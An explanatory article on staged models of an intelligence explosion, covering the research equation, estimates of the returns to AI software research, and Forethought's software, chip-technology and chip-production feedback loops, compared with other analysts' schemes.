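# Staged models of an intelligence explosion: AI software, then chip design, then industry

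## What is an intelligence explosion, and when does a feedback loop speed up?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) becomes more capable very rapidly because AI systems do the work of improving AI. Several analysts expect it to come in stages, if it comes at all. AI would first improve its own software, then the design of computer chips, and finally chip production and the factories, mines and power plants it depends on. The idea is sixty years old and was mostly speculation until AI companies began to hand their research to their own systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, AI systems wrote only a few per cent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% of it by May 2026.

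Writers disagree about how much growth counts as an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues require only that AI compress advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. AI progress could meet Chan and colleagues' definition without coming anywhere near the stricter one.

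### Good's argument and the step it skips

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine "could design even better machines", which could in turn design better ones. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

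The argument establishes a sequence of machines, each better than its designer, but not that the steps stay large. That depends on an unstated premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis in *The Singularity* (2010). It assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain in one generation instead yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine still improves on its predecessor, but the sequence never gets more than about 21% above its starting point.

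Past research gives good reason to worry about shrinking steps. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort across industries, products and firms was rising substantially while the yield per researcher fell sharply. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of components on a chip. Sustaining that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers at the time of the study as in the early 1970s.

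None of this refutes Good's argument. Chalmers points out that the proportionality thesis need not hold forever. It could hold for only a hundred steps, say, if those were enough to reach superintelligence. But Good was too confident in saying that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Whether one does depends on how much better each round of improvement makes the next one.

### Feedback loops, and something to count

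A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes one of its inputs. Such loops are common, and most don't cause an explosion. Better chips run better chip-design tools, for instance, and Cunningham and colleagues think most technologies are arguably part of a feedback loop.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, gives a simple numerical example. A system turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output is added to the inputs. Inputs therefore grow by 2 units, or 1%. Once inputs reach 400, they need 4 new units to keep growing at 1%, so output must have doubled to 40. If output has risen to 80, inputs grow at 2%, and if the pattern holds, they grow at 4% once they reach 800. If output has risen only to 30, growth slows to 0.75%. All three cases have a positive feedback loop, but growth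 speeds up only if output more than doubles when inputs double.

Over the long run, human population grew like a feedback loop that speeds up. By Forethought's rounded figures, it took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, reaching 6.4 billion in 2000. More people meant more farmers, and also more people to think of better ways to farm.

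Applying this to AI requires a unit of output, and intelligence is an awkward one. Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an explosion works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Most of the recent models therefore use effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A company that learns to do the same work with half the calculations doubles its effective compute without buying a chip. Analysts measure growth over long periods in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Ten doublings multiply effective compute by 1,024, which is slightly more than three orders of magnitude. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that effective compute in AI training has recently grown roughly tenfold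 a year, and they assume that better software accounts for half of recent AI progress.

Efficiency is easier to model than intelligence, but a model built on efficiency describes what Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls an "efficiency explosion", in which AI of the same intelligence becomes cheaper and more plentiful. Davidson and Houlden try to include gains in capability by converting them into equivalent gains in efficiency. If a smarter model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count the improvement as one doubling of software. They acknowledge that this conversion rests on some fairly speculative assumptions.

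### The research equation

Economists already had a tool for this problem. The growth models of the early 1990s implied that more research should mean faster growth, and the record of the industrial countries did not bear them out. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified model that fits the record better, and most recent work on AI feedback starts from its central equation. In the notation now usual in that work, it reads:

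dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which technology improves. On the right:

- A is the level of technology already reached. For AI software, read it as efficiency: how much useful work the programs get out of each unit of computing power.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant for the productivity of a researcher. It sets the overall pace and has no bearing on whether the pace rises or falls.
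- λ (lambda), at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. At λ = 1 twice the researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, they make it about 1.5 times as fast.
- β (beta), above 0, expresses how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate that a given research staff can achieve by 2^(−β), so at β = 1 it halves.

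*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of what β stands for in AI. Researchers can discover only once that removing duplicated text from training data helps, or that they had the wrong balance between model size and quantity of data. After such discoveries, further gains take more work.

With a fixed research staff, the equation gives growth that slows indefinitely. Jones avoided this by assuming a growing population. If the number of researchers rises by a steady percentage each year, technology settles at a growth rate of λ/β times that percentage. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and it can be estimated from historical data by dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research input. If research effort grows by 10% a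 year and efficiency by 12%, r is 1.2. Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

Now let AI do the research. The supply of labour is then the physical computing power given over to it, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software turns computing power into research: L = C × A. Put that into the equation and A appears twice on the right-hand side, once because past discoveries make new ones harder and once because better software means more researchers:

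dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Divide by A, and the growth rate of technology comes out as δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). With C held constant, everything hangs on the sign of λ − β. If β is larger than λ, so that r is below 1, the growth rate falls as technology improves and the loop fades. If the two are equal, r is 1 and growth is exponential at a steady rate. If λ is larger, r is above 1 and each advance raises the growth rate, which is acceleration. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 there as well, but the values are otherwise not comparable.)

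"Fading" here means that when r is below 1, each doubling of technology takes longer than the last. Technology still improves without limit, at least in the equation.

The weak step in the derivation is L = C × A, which counts twice as many copies of a model as twice the research labour, whatever the model can do. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, so Tadepalli's own model separates what AI can do from how efficiently it does it. Ord is less concerned and treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on raising their intelligence.

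### Ten doublings

An example shows how much the pace of software progress depends on r. Suppose the stock of chips is fixed, researchers never duplicate effort (λ = 1), and the first doubling of software efficiency after AI takes over the research takes 4 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.35 | 1 | 0.89 |
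| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 13 months | 4 months | 2.5 months |
| Tenth doubling | 58 months | 4 months | 1.4 months |
| First ten doublings together | 214 months | 40 months | 25 months |
| All doublings, however many | no end date | no end date | 37 months |

A thousandfold gain takes about two years if r is 1.2 and nearly eighteen if r is 0.7. Both values are well inside the range of 0.4 to 3.6 that Davidson and Houlden consider possible for AI software.

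Duplication of effort affects how quickly doubling times change, but not whether they shrink or grow. The multiplier is 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), which moves closer to 1 as λ gets smaller. Davidson and Houlden's central value for λ is 0.3, which also allows for experiments needing computing power that more labour does not supply. At r = 1.2, each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last. Ten doublings take 34 months instead of 25, and the end date in the last row moves from 37 months to almost ten years. So progress accelerates when r is above 1, but people may not notice the acceleration in the first year or two.

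The assumption that the stock of chips is fixed matters just as much. If the stock, C, grows at a steady rate, a software loop with r below 1 settles into exponential growth at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of C, instead of fading away. At r = 0.7, the multiple is about 2.3, so if the stock of chips doubled every year, software efficiency would double a little more than twice a year for as long as the stock of chips kept doubling. Faster growth in chips therefore produces proportionally faster growth in software efficiency, so improvements in chips and chip factories matter even where software cannot accelerate on its own.

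### A jump in speed is not yet acceleration

When AI takes over research, the research workforce suddenly becomes much larger and faster, so progress jumps to a higher speed. The feedback loop then begins, and whether progress speeds up or slows down from there depends on r. Either the initial jump or the later change in speed can occur without the other, though people often conflate them.

Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold. They expect software progress to become only perhaps 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32, because so many researchers would duplicate work and wait for the same chips. A larger speed-up shortens the whole timetable in proportion, but it doesn't affect whether later doublings come faster than earlier ones.

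Suppose software efficiency had been doubling every 4 months under human researchers, and the first doubling under AI takes half a month, an eightfold jump in speed. With r = 0.7 and no duplication, progress then slows continuously, and after seven doublings it is back to 4 months per doubling. Those seven doublings take ten months, compared with 28 at the old pace. This arguably counts as an intelligence explosion for Chan and colleagues, but for Cunningham and colleagues it is not even a self-sustaining acceleration.

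With r = 1.2 and a small initial jump, the order is reversed, so little seems to happen for a while and the dramatic change comes late.

### Why the end date is not a forecast

The 37 months in the table are the total time taken by infinitely many doublings of software efficiency, each shorter than the last by the same proportion. This total is finite, so in theory software efficiency passes every finite level before month 37. Mathematicians call this a singularity. The growth is called hyperbolic because the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing.

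The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff found such a series in 1985, and Ord retells it. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI takes over the research behind the doubling. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The doubling times add up to four years, so the series ends then. In the research equation, this series has λ = 1, meaning that researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and β = 0, meaning that ideas never get harder to find. The number of researchers behind Moore's Law has risen eighteenfold, which is evidence against β = 0. Still, any r above 1 produces some end date, and a β above 0 but below λ only delays it.

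Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to actually become infinite. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise treats sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption in finite natural systems. Something missing from the equation must limit growth before the date when the equation predicts infinity. One candidate is the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the loop. Ord proves that if this time has some minimum above zero, no singularity is possible, however large the gain from each round. Another candidate is a limit on efficiency. Davidson and Houlden give roughly this example: no program will ever make a pocket calculator perform as well as a human expert.

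Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) guesses, with large uncertainty, that software can improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings, before it reaches a ceiling. If r stayed at 1.2, software would reach that ceiling only eleven days before the mathematical end date, and the last doubling would take little more than a day. Davidson and Houlden make the gentler and probably more realistic assumption that r falls by an equal amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. In the worked example, r then drops below 1 after seven doublings, so progress stops accelerating after a roughly hundredfold gain, and the remaining ten orders of magnitude come at a slowing pace. The quickest doubling takes about two and a half months, and the first ten take 29 months instead of 25.

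That particular path depends on guesses about the ceiling and about how r declines towards it, and there is little evidence for either. It is less doubtful that growth follows an S-curve, accelerating for a time and then flattening. Hyperbolic equations can describe the steep part well, and capabilities change so much during it that a model that holds only for those months or years may still cover most of what matters.

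## Which stages do analysts distinguish, and why in that order?

The research equation takes computing power, C, as given, but AI could also do the work that increases it. Computing power depends on how many chips there are and how well each one performs, so effective compute is the product of three things:

effective compute = number of chips × performance per chip × software efficiency

Staged accounts of an intelligence explosion mostly concern when AI takes over the work behind AI software, chip design and industry. Most analysts who use stages put software first. They agree much less on how many stages follow, and on whether one must finish before the next begins.

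### From hardware to software

The earliest mathematical models of an intelligence explosion, such as Solomonoff's, were about hardware. Ord notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote similar equations around 2000.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, questioned a forecast that Moravec, Solomonoff and others had based on the same trend. ("Singularity" here means the explosion itself, not a mathematical end date.) The forecast was that computers as powerful as a human brain would become cheap within several decades and that programmers would probably produce human-level AI within two decades after that, so it would probably exist before 2060. The doubtful step is from hardware to software. In a summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg explained that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the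 number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Perhaps progress in AI depended on rare insights that more people and faster machines do little to speed up.

If hardware is the bottleneck, Sandberg argued, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, and the explosion can go no faster than the supply of hardware grows. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will have run ahead, and the makers can run many copies at once. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and expected it to make the explosion sharp. A late explosion would therefore be more abrupt than an early one. Salamon (2011) used the same idea as one of four reasons to expect rapid progress after human-level AI.

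The prediction that an intelligence explosion would start gently has held up poorly, because today's largest models take far more computing power to train than to run. A company that can barely afford to train such a model can therefore run many copies of it. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers.

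An overhang, however, provides only a one-off jump from chips that were standing idle. The software explosion described in the current literature doesn't need idle chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply to sceptics who doubt that AI could build better chips fast enough. They argue that AI might not have to, because better training methods, data and model designs can get much more out of existing chips. Such gains can continue after the jump is over if the returns to research are high enough.

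### Three loops

Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought brought software and hardware into a single scheme in March 2025. They distinguish three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves everything about AI other than the chips. This includes training algorithms, artificially generated training data, enhancements added after the main training run, and ways of using more computing power while a model works on an answer. The central example is an AI company in which AI does all the research and engineering.
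- In the chip-technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips. It takes over all the thinking in the research departments of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Existing factories can then turn out better chips.
- In the chip-production loop, AI and robots increase the quantity of chips. They take over all the labour of building and running chip factories, including mining the raw materials and transporting them.

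Both hardware loops work even if software doesn't improve. With more computing power, a company can train a more capable model. It can also run more copies of its existing model, which is like hiring more researchers. Those copies then design better chips, or better robots to build more factories.

Forethought sorts the loops by the kind of work that AI takes over, which does not quite match the three factors in the formula. For example, if research at TSMC gets more chips out of an existing factory, the number of chips rises, but Forethought counts the gain as part of the chip-technology loop.

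### How the loops combine into explosions

In this scheme, a software explosion needs only the software loop. An AI-technology explosion also needs the chip-technology loop, but no robots. A full-stack explosion needs all three loops.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill accept that an explosion could in principle involve any combination of loops in any order. They single out these three because they expect the loops to start in sequence and to keep running once started. A stalled loop can also revive, because new chip designs allow for software written to suit them and a larger stock of chips makes new kinds of training possible. In the research equation, a growing stock of chips similarly sustains a software loop that would otherwise fade.

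A later kind of explosion can therefore happen even if an earlier kind does not. If software research ran into steeply diminishing returns that AI companies couldn't get round without more chips, there would be no software explosion. AI could still design better chips, though, and progress in software and chips together might accelerate where software alone had not. Forethought thinks acceleration is more likely for the explosions that involve more loops. An earlier kind can also happen without a later one, since a software explosion might run into its limits without changing chip factories much. The world could see all three kinds in order, only one or two of them, or none.

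Forethought expects an AI-technology explosion to be less sudden than a software explosion, which can run its course on the chips that companies already own. Adding a feedback loop to a software explosion could only make it faster, but the comparison assumes a world in which software alone was not enough, so progress has to wait for new chips to be made.

The stages are loosely defined because Forethought sets no minimum speed for an explosion. It describes a software explosion as rapid and accelerating, but says an intelligence explosion could happen without acceleration. If AI improved software a thousandfold in a year and progress then stalled until better chips arrived, people could disagree about whether a software explosion had happened or an AI-technology explosion was just starting.

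### Does the order hold up?

The simplest argument for this order is that software can be improved with less delay than chips. Training a new model takes about three months, by Forethought's estimate, while building a new chip factory takes years. Even if AI took over software research and chip research on the same day, software would go through several rounds of improvement before the first improved chips were available in quantity. Companies that want fast progress also have the most reason to automate the work that produces results soonest. This argument is fairly robust because it doesn't depend on guessing which job AI will master first.

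The other arguments do depend on that. Software research takes place entirely on computers. Aschenbrenner describes it as reading the literature, thinking of ideas, testing them in experiments, interpreting the results and starting again, none of which needs a robot. Some of the biggest advances of the past decade were also very simple, such as adding a step that normalises the numbers passing through a network, or fixing a bug. This is a good reason to expect AI to take over software research before factory work, but a much weaker reason to expect it to do so before chip research, which Forethought also counts as virtual.

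Virtual work is not necessarily easy to automate. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, but writing code is only part of research. In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guesses that if AI agents had to do all AI research without humans, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. Cotra is not certain, and thinks tens of thousands of agents producing lots of bad code might still advance the field a little over years.

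Forethought puts software ahead of chip research because AI companies can observe their own researchers at work and generate whatever training data they need. But specialists at other companies hold much of the knowledge behind chips, which they learned from other specialists. Chip research also involves a wider variety of tasks.

Some of this depends on which companies employ the specialists, and contracts could change it. A chip company could let an AI company train models on its records, and Google already develops both AI models and the chips that run them. But a contract can't transfer knowledge that nobody has written down. An AI system would have to learn it by working alongside the specialists or rediscover it by experiment.

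Experiments are the more serious difficulty. A program can test a new training algorithm and score the result automatically, while a new way of making chips has to be tested on actual silicon. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up research across science most where reasoning and simulation are enough, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. Chip technology includes both kinds of work. Factories can begin printing a new chip design within weeks, but a new lithography machine from ASML has to be built and installed before they can use it. The case for putting chip research after software is therefore strong for manufacturing research and weaker for chip design.

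Chip production comes last in Forethought's order because it needs robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but say it is improving rapidly. The two main barriers they see are controlling robots and making them cheaply. Aschenbrenner no longer considers robots a serious obstacle, arguing that the hardware is nearly good enough and that mostly algorithmic problems remain, which millions of automated AI researchers would be good at solving. Aschenbrenner therefore expects robots to cause a few years of delay at most.

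If that is right, software still comes first, but software progress shortens the gap before the last stage. Aschenbrenner acknowledges a weakness in this argument. Language models learned from the internet, and no comparable dataset exists for robot movements. Physical tests also take longer than simulated ones, and people would have to build the first large batch of robots before robots could build more.

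Human workers could do some of the physical work until robots can. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra asks whether the people who keep AI running would need their own expertise or whether AI could direct them. If AI direction is enough, AI could speed up the construction of chip factories well before robots can do the work. Slow progress in robotics would then delay full automation more than it delays growth.

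Money complicates the order further, because it already connects AI to chip production. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that leading AI companies increase their computing power three- to fourfold a year, while their revenue grows four- to fivefold. Better AI earns more, the earnings buy more chips, and the chips make AI better. This loop can run without robots in factories. Cunningham and colleagues also model economic loops, in which higher output pays for more computing power and data while AI improves its own algorithms. AI companies have also raised hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, so their purchases don't yet prove that the loop pays for itself. Still, Forethought's order is best read as the order in which AI takes over the work, because the supply of chips responds to better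 AI long before AI makes the chips.

### Why three?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call their choice of three loops natural but somewhat arbitrary, and they suggest several ways to divide them further:

- Within software, fine-tuning and other improvements to a finished model take days or weeks, while training a new model takes months. Training data that comes from physical experiments takes longer still.
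- Within chip technology, NVIDIA's design work pays off much sooner than ASML's research. Basic materials science can take longer than either.
- Within chip production, assembling the last parts of a factory is quick compared with making the machines that make the machines that ASML needs.

These differences are a problem for the scheme if each loop can move only as fast as its slowest part. Forethought argues that the loops can move faster than that, because AI will take over the quick parts first and the resulting progress should shorten the delays elsewhere. It adds that the slow parts seem to account for only a small share of past progress. But Forethought counts ASML's research among the main sources of progress in chips, and that research often improves chips only after manufacturers have built new factories or refitted old ones. At least part of the chip-technology loop therefore has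 the delays of the chip-production loop.

The border between the two hardware loops causes trouble in another way. Forethought estimates that chip technology could add about six orders of magnitude to effective compute, and bases the figure on how many calculations a chip could perform per joule, the standard unit of energy. That amounts to a different formula:

effective compute = power supply × calculations per joule × software efficiency

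If researchers find a way to make an existing chip at half the cost, the same money buys twice as many chips, which together use twice as much power. In the new formula, the whole gain appears under power supply, as if it came from industrial expansion rather than research. A ceiling on calculations per joule leaves out all such improvements. The combined ceiling for all three loops is unaffected, because it depends only on the total power available and the maximum calculations per joule, but the separate figures for chip technology and chip production are less reliable.

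"Chip production" may also be too narrow a name for the last loop, because more chips eventually require more power plants, mines and the industries that supply them. A full-stack explosion might look more like rapid growth across the whole economy than a campaign to build chip factories.

### Other ways to divide the explosion

In several of the other schemes, that wider economy is a separate stage. They also differ in what marks the end of a stage.

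| | Stages or loops | What marks the end of a stage | Successive or overlapping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Sandberg | A wait for human-level software, then an explosion on spare hardware | The first human-level AI ends the wait | Successive |
| Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness | Automated AI research, then other thinking work, robotics, science and industry | Superintelligence, which opens up the other fields | AI research first, the rest overlapping |
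| Forethought | Software, chip technology, chip production | No fixed test; a loop slows as it nears its limits | Successive starts, then overlapping |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Intelligence, technology and industrial explosions | No fixed end; AI matching human research effort and self-sustaining robot industry mark new beginnings | Overlapping |
| 80,000 Hours | Algorithms, chip hardware, robotic workers, perhaps also productivity | Diminishing returns, chips that no longer earn their cost, physical limits | Successive in fast scenarios, overlapping in slow ones |
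| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | AI research and AI production | How much output would fall without humans | Mostly successive |
| Cunningham and colleagues | No stages; a core software loop and economic loops | None | Simultaneous |

Only Forethought gives chip research a stage of its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat it as one part of a technology explosion that covers all of science and engineering. They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their cautious scenario, training runs stop growing and no software loop takes off, but ordinary efficiency gains and more chips for running models still increase AI research effort ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

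A technology explosion could thus happen without a software explosion, much as an AI-technology explosion could in Forethought's scheme. The calculation is more reliable on how much thinking AI could supply than on how useful that thinking would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect additional thinking to become less valuable when laboratories and equipment don't keep up, and the 10,000-fold figure is an assumption about how much this matters.

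Cotra's scheme has the clearest tests. They are all based on what would happen to output in a field if every human stopped working in it. In every major sector so far, output would fall to zero. In farming, for example, tractors still need people to drive them. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can keep a field going without people, however badly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise output. Chess programs are already past that last point, since a human partner adds nothing.

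Cotra applies these tests to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, chip factories, their equipment suppliers, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. In research, Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. It would reach the same levels in production later, as companies deploy AI more widely and build enough robots. Nobody is likely to carry out the tests, however. As Cotra points out, no company would hand its research to AI that could only just manage it, so adequacy may pass unnoticed.

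The last stage could end with a related milestone, AI self-sufficiency. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes watching for a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, and considers this plausible within five to ten years. The milestone is close to adequacy in production and would come well before supremacy. It is harder to achieve than automating chip factories, because the AI would also have to maintain the power stations, mines and transport.

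80,000 Hours emphasizes what each loop earns. Its chip-hardware loop combines better chips, more chips and the revenue that pays for them. Without robots, this loop stops when another chip would earn less than it costs, perhaps because everyone already has the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking every small decision. Robots remove that limit by giving AI physical work to do. If AI also improves the technology that robots use, each robot produces more. 80,000 Hours describes this as arguably a fourth loop, driven by productivity.

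80,000 Hours sorts the forecasters into two camps. One expects algorithms to drive an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, after which chips and robots become the main drivers. Its members tend to come from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science. The other camp, which includes more economists, expects little from algorithms alone. It expects AI, technology and industry to speed up together over 5 to 20 years, driven mainly by chips and robotic workers. The camps disagree mainly about how far software can improve before it needs more hardware, and less about which feedback loops exist.

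## Could better software alone produce an explosion?

If the stock of chips stays fixed, software progress accelerates only when the returns to research, r, exceed 1. Most estimates of r for AI software are a little above 1, but their error bars extend below it. The estimates also come from years when people did the research and the stock of chips was growing fast, so analysts have to adjust them before applying them to AI researchers working with a fixed stock. The question is still open mainly because these adjustments are larger than the gap between the estimates and 1.

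### Estimating r from past research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. The cost of running a model of given ability fell faster, halving about every 3.6 months from November 2021, but some of that drop came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Forethought chooses a figure between the two and assumes that software efficiency doubles every 6 months.

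Research effort is harder to measure, and most studies just count researchers. Epoch AI did this for computer vision, the branch of AI that recognises images, and got a central estimate of 1.4. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later counted people who had published papers, and found a somewhat lower value for computer vision and a higher one for language models.

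| Field | Central estimate of r | Range, where available |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer vision (Epoch AI's earlier estimate) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | |
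| Algorithms in general | about 4 | |

The language-model figure matters most, because AI that does research will probably be built on such models. Forethought got the figure in the last row, which matters least, by dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by 7% annual growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, and warns readers not to put much weight on the result.

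Even for today's leading AI companies, r depends heavily on how research effort is measured. Tadepalli puts software efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, which makes r about 1.1. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, which would make r about 4. If the computing power used in experiments also counts as research effort, effort has grown more than threefold a year and r drops to 0.8. Company headcount is probably the best of these measures for frontier AI, but it overstates the growth in effort to the extent that the companies hired people already doing similar research elsewhere.

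### Adjusting for a fixed stock of chips

Forethought first adjusts the historical estimates upwards. Most cover only training efficiency and leave out improvements to a finished model, such as fine-tuning or software that lets it use tools. These gains multiply with the gains in training, and could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities could plausibly double it again. This brings the best guess for r to between 1 and 4.

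The next adjustment lowers the estimate. Historically, the number of chips was growing, so researchers could run more and larger experiments each year. They could also look for algorithms that work only at previously untried scales, where easy discoveries remained. Neither would be possible with a fixed stock of chips, so Forethought cuts its range to between 0.5 and 2.

None of these corrections comes from a measurement. Each roughly doubles or halves the estimate, while the raw estimate for computer vision is only 40% above the threshold. An analyst who accepted only the downward correction would conclude that software alone would not produce an explosion, and the historical data could not refute this.

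Two further problems could push r either way. Chan and colleagues point out that the existing estimates measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on how efficiently it runs models. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both. The underlying growth equations have also been tested only against technologies that improved by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

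Davidson and Houlden also start from the computer vision data and make similar corrections in both directions. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with the uncertain inputs drawn at random from their ranges. The inputs are r, the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and the distance to the limits of software.

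Davidson and Houlden conclude that software alone would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and they put the chance of compressing more than ten years at about 20%. Effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, so three years of progress would mean software becoming a thousand times as efficient, and ten years would mean ten billion times. They therefore expect a dramatic speed-up, but probably not the near-vertical takeoff some writers have in mind.

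The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative of the three inputs. Davidson asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, and had others review the answers. In a later discussion of the paper, Davidson accepted that it was fair to criticize the simulation for greatly understating the uncertainty and therefore giving too little probability to extreme explosions. A wider range would also include cases where software reaches its limits early, which would make small explosions more likely.

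### How quickly progress would speed up

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three branches of AI research and use the result to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. They assume that AI does all the research and start from today's pace, at which software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

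This timetable depends on an unusual value for λ, the allowance for duplicated work, which the standard equation caps at 1. Chan and colleagues use an average of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. With the same r of about 1.4 and λ set to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months. With λ at 0.3, the central value in Davidson and Houlden, it takes six years and 40 doublings of software efficiency. Forethought guesses that software can improve by 40 doublings before it reaches its ceiling, so the speed-up would barely be complete before progress had to stop.

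These timetables leave out the initial jump in speed. If AI researchers made progress eight times as fast from the day they took over, the six years would shrink to nine months. An r of 1.4 is therefore compatible with either a sudden explosion or a slow one, depending on the size of that jump.

### Two conditions instead of one

The models so far treat AI research as a single kind of work, which AI either does or doesn't do. Tadepalli divides it into many tasks and tracks AI's capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, with people doing the rest. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on its tasks per unit of computing power.

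The tasks complement one another, so a large supply of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, a value borrowed from an economic model of AI automation because no estimate for AI research exists. (At zero, a shortage of any one task would limit the whole.)

If AI quickly becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks it can't do will eventually determine the pace of research, which economists call a Baumol effect. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited, free AI labour raises research output to only about six times what the human staff could produce alone, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Progress can accelerate indefinitely only if the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking fast enough.

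If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, AI takes over more tasks, but the same chips supply the same amount of AI labour, which is spread across more tasks. Research output can't exceed the work of the human staff plus that AI labour. Because the workforce is fixed and ideas get harder to find, progress slows. In this model, efficiency gains increase the supply of AI researchers, just as population growth increases the supply of human ones.

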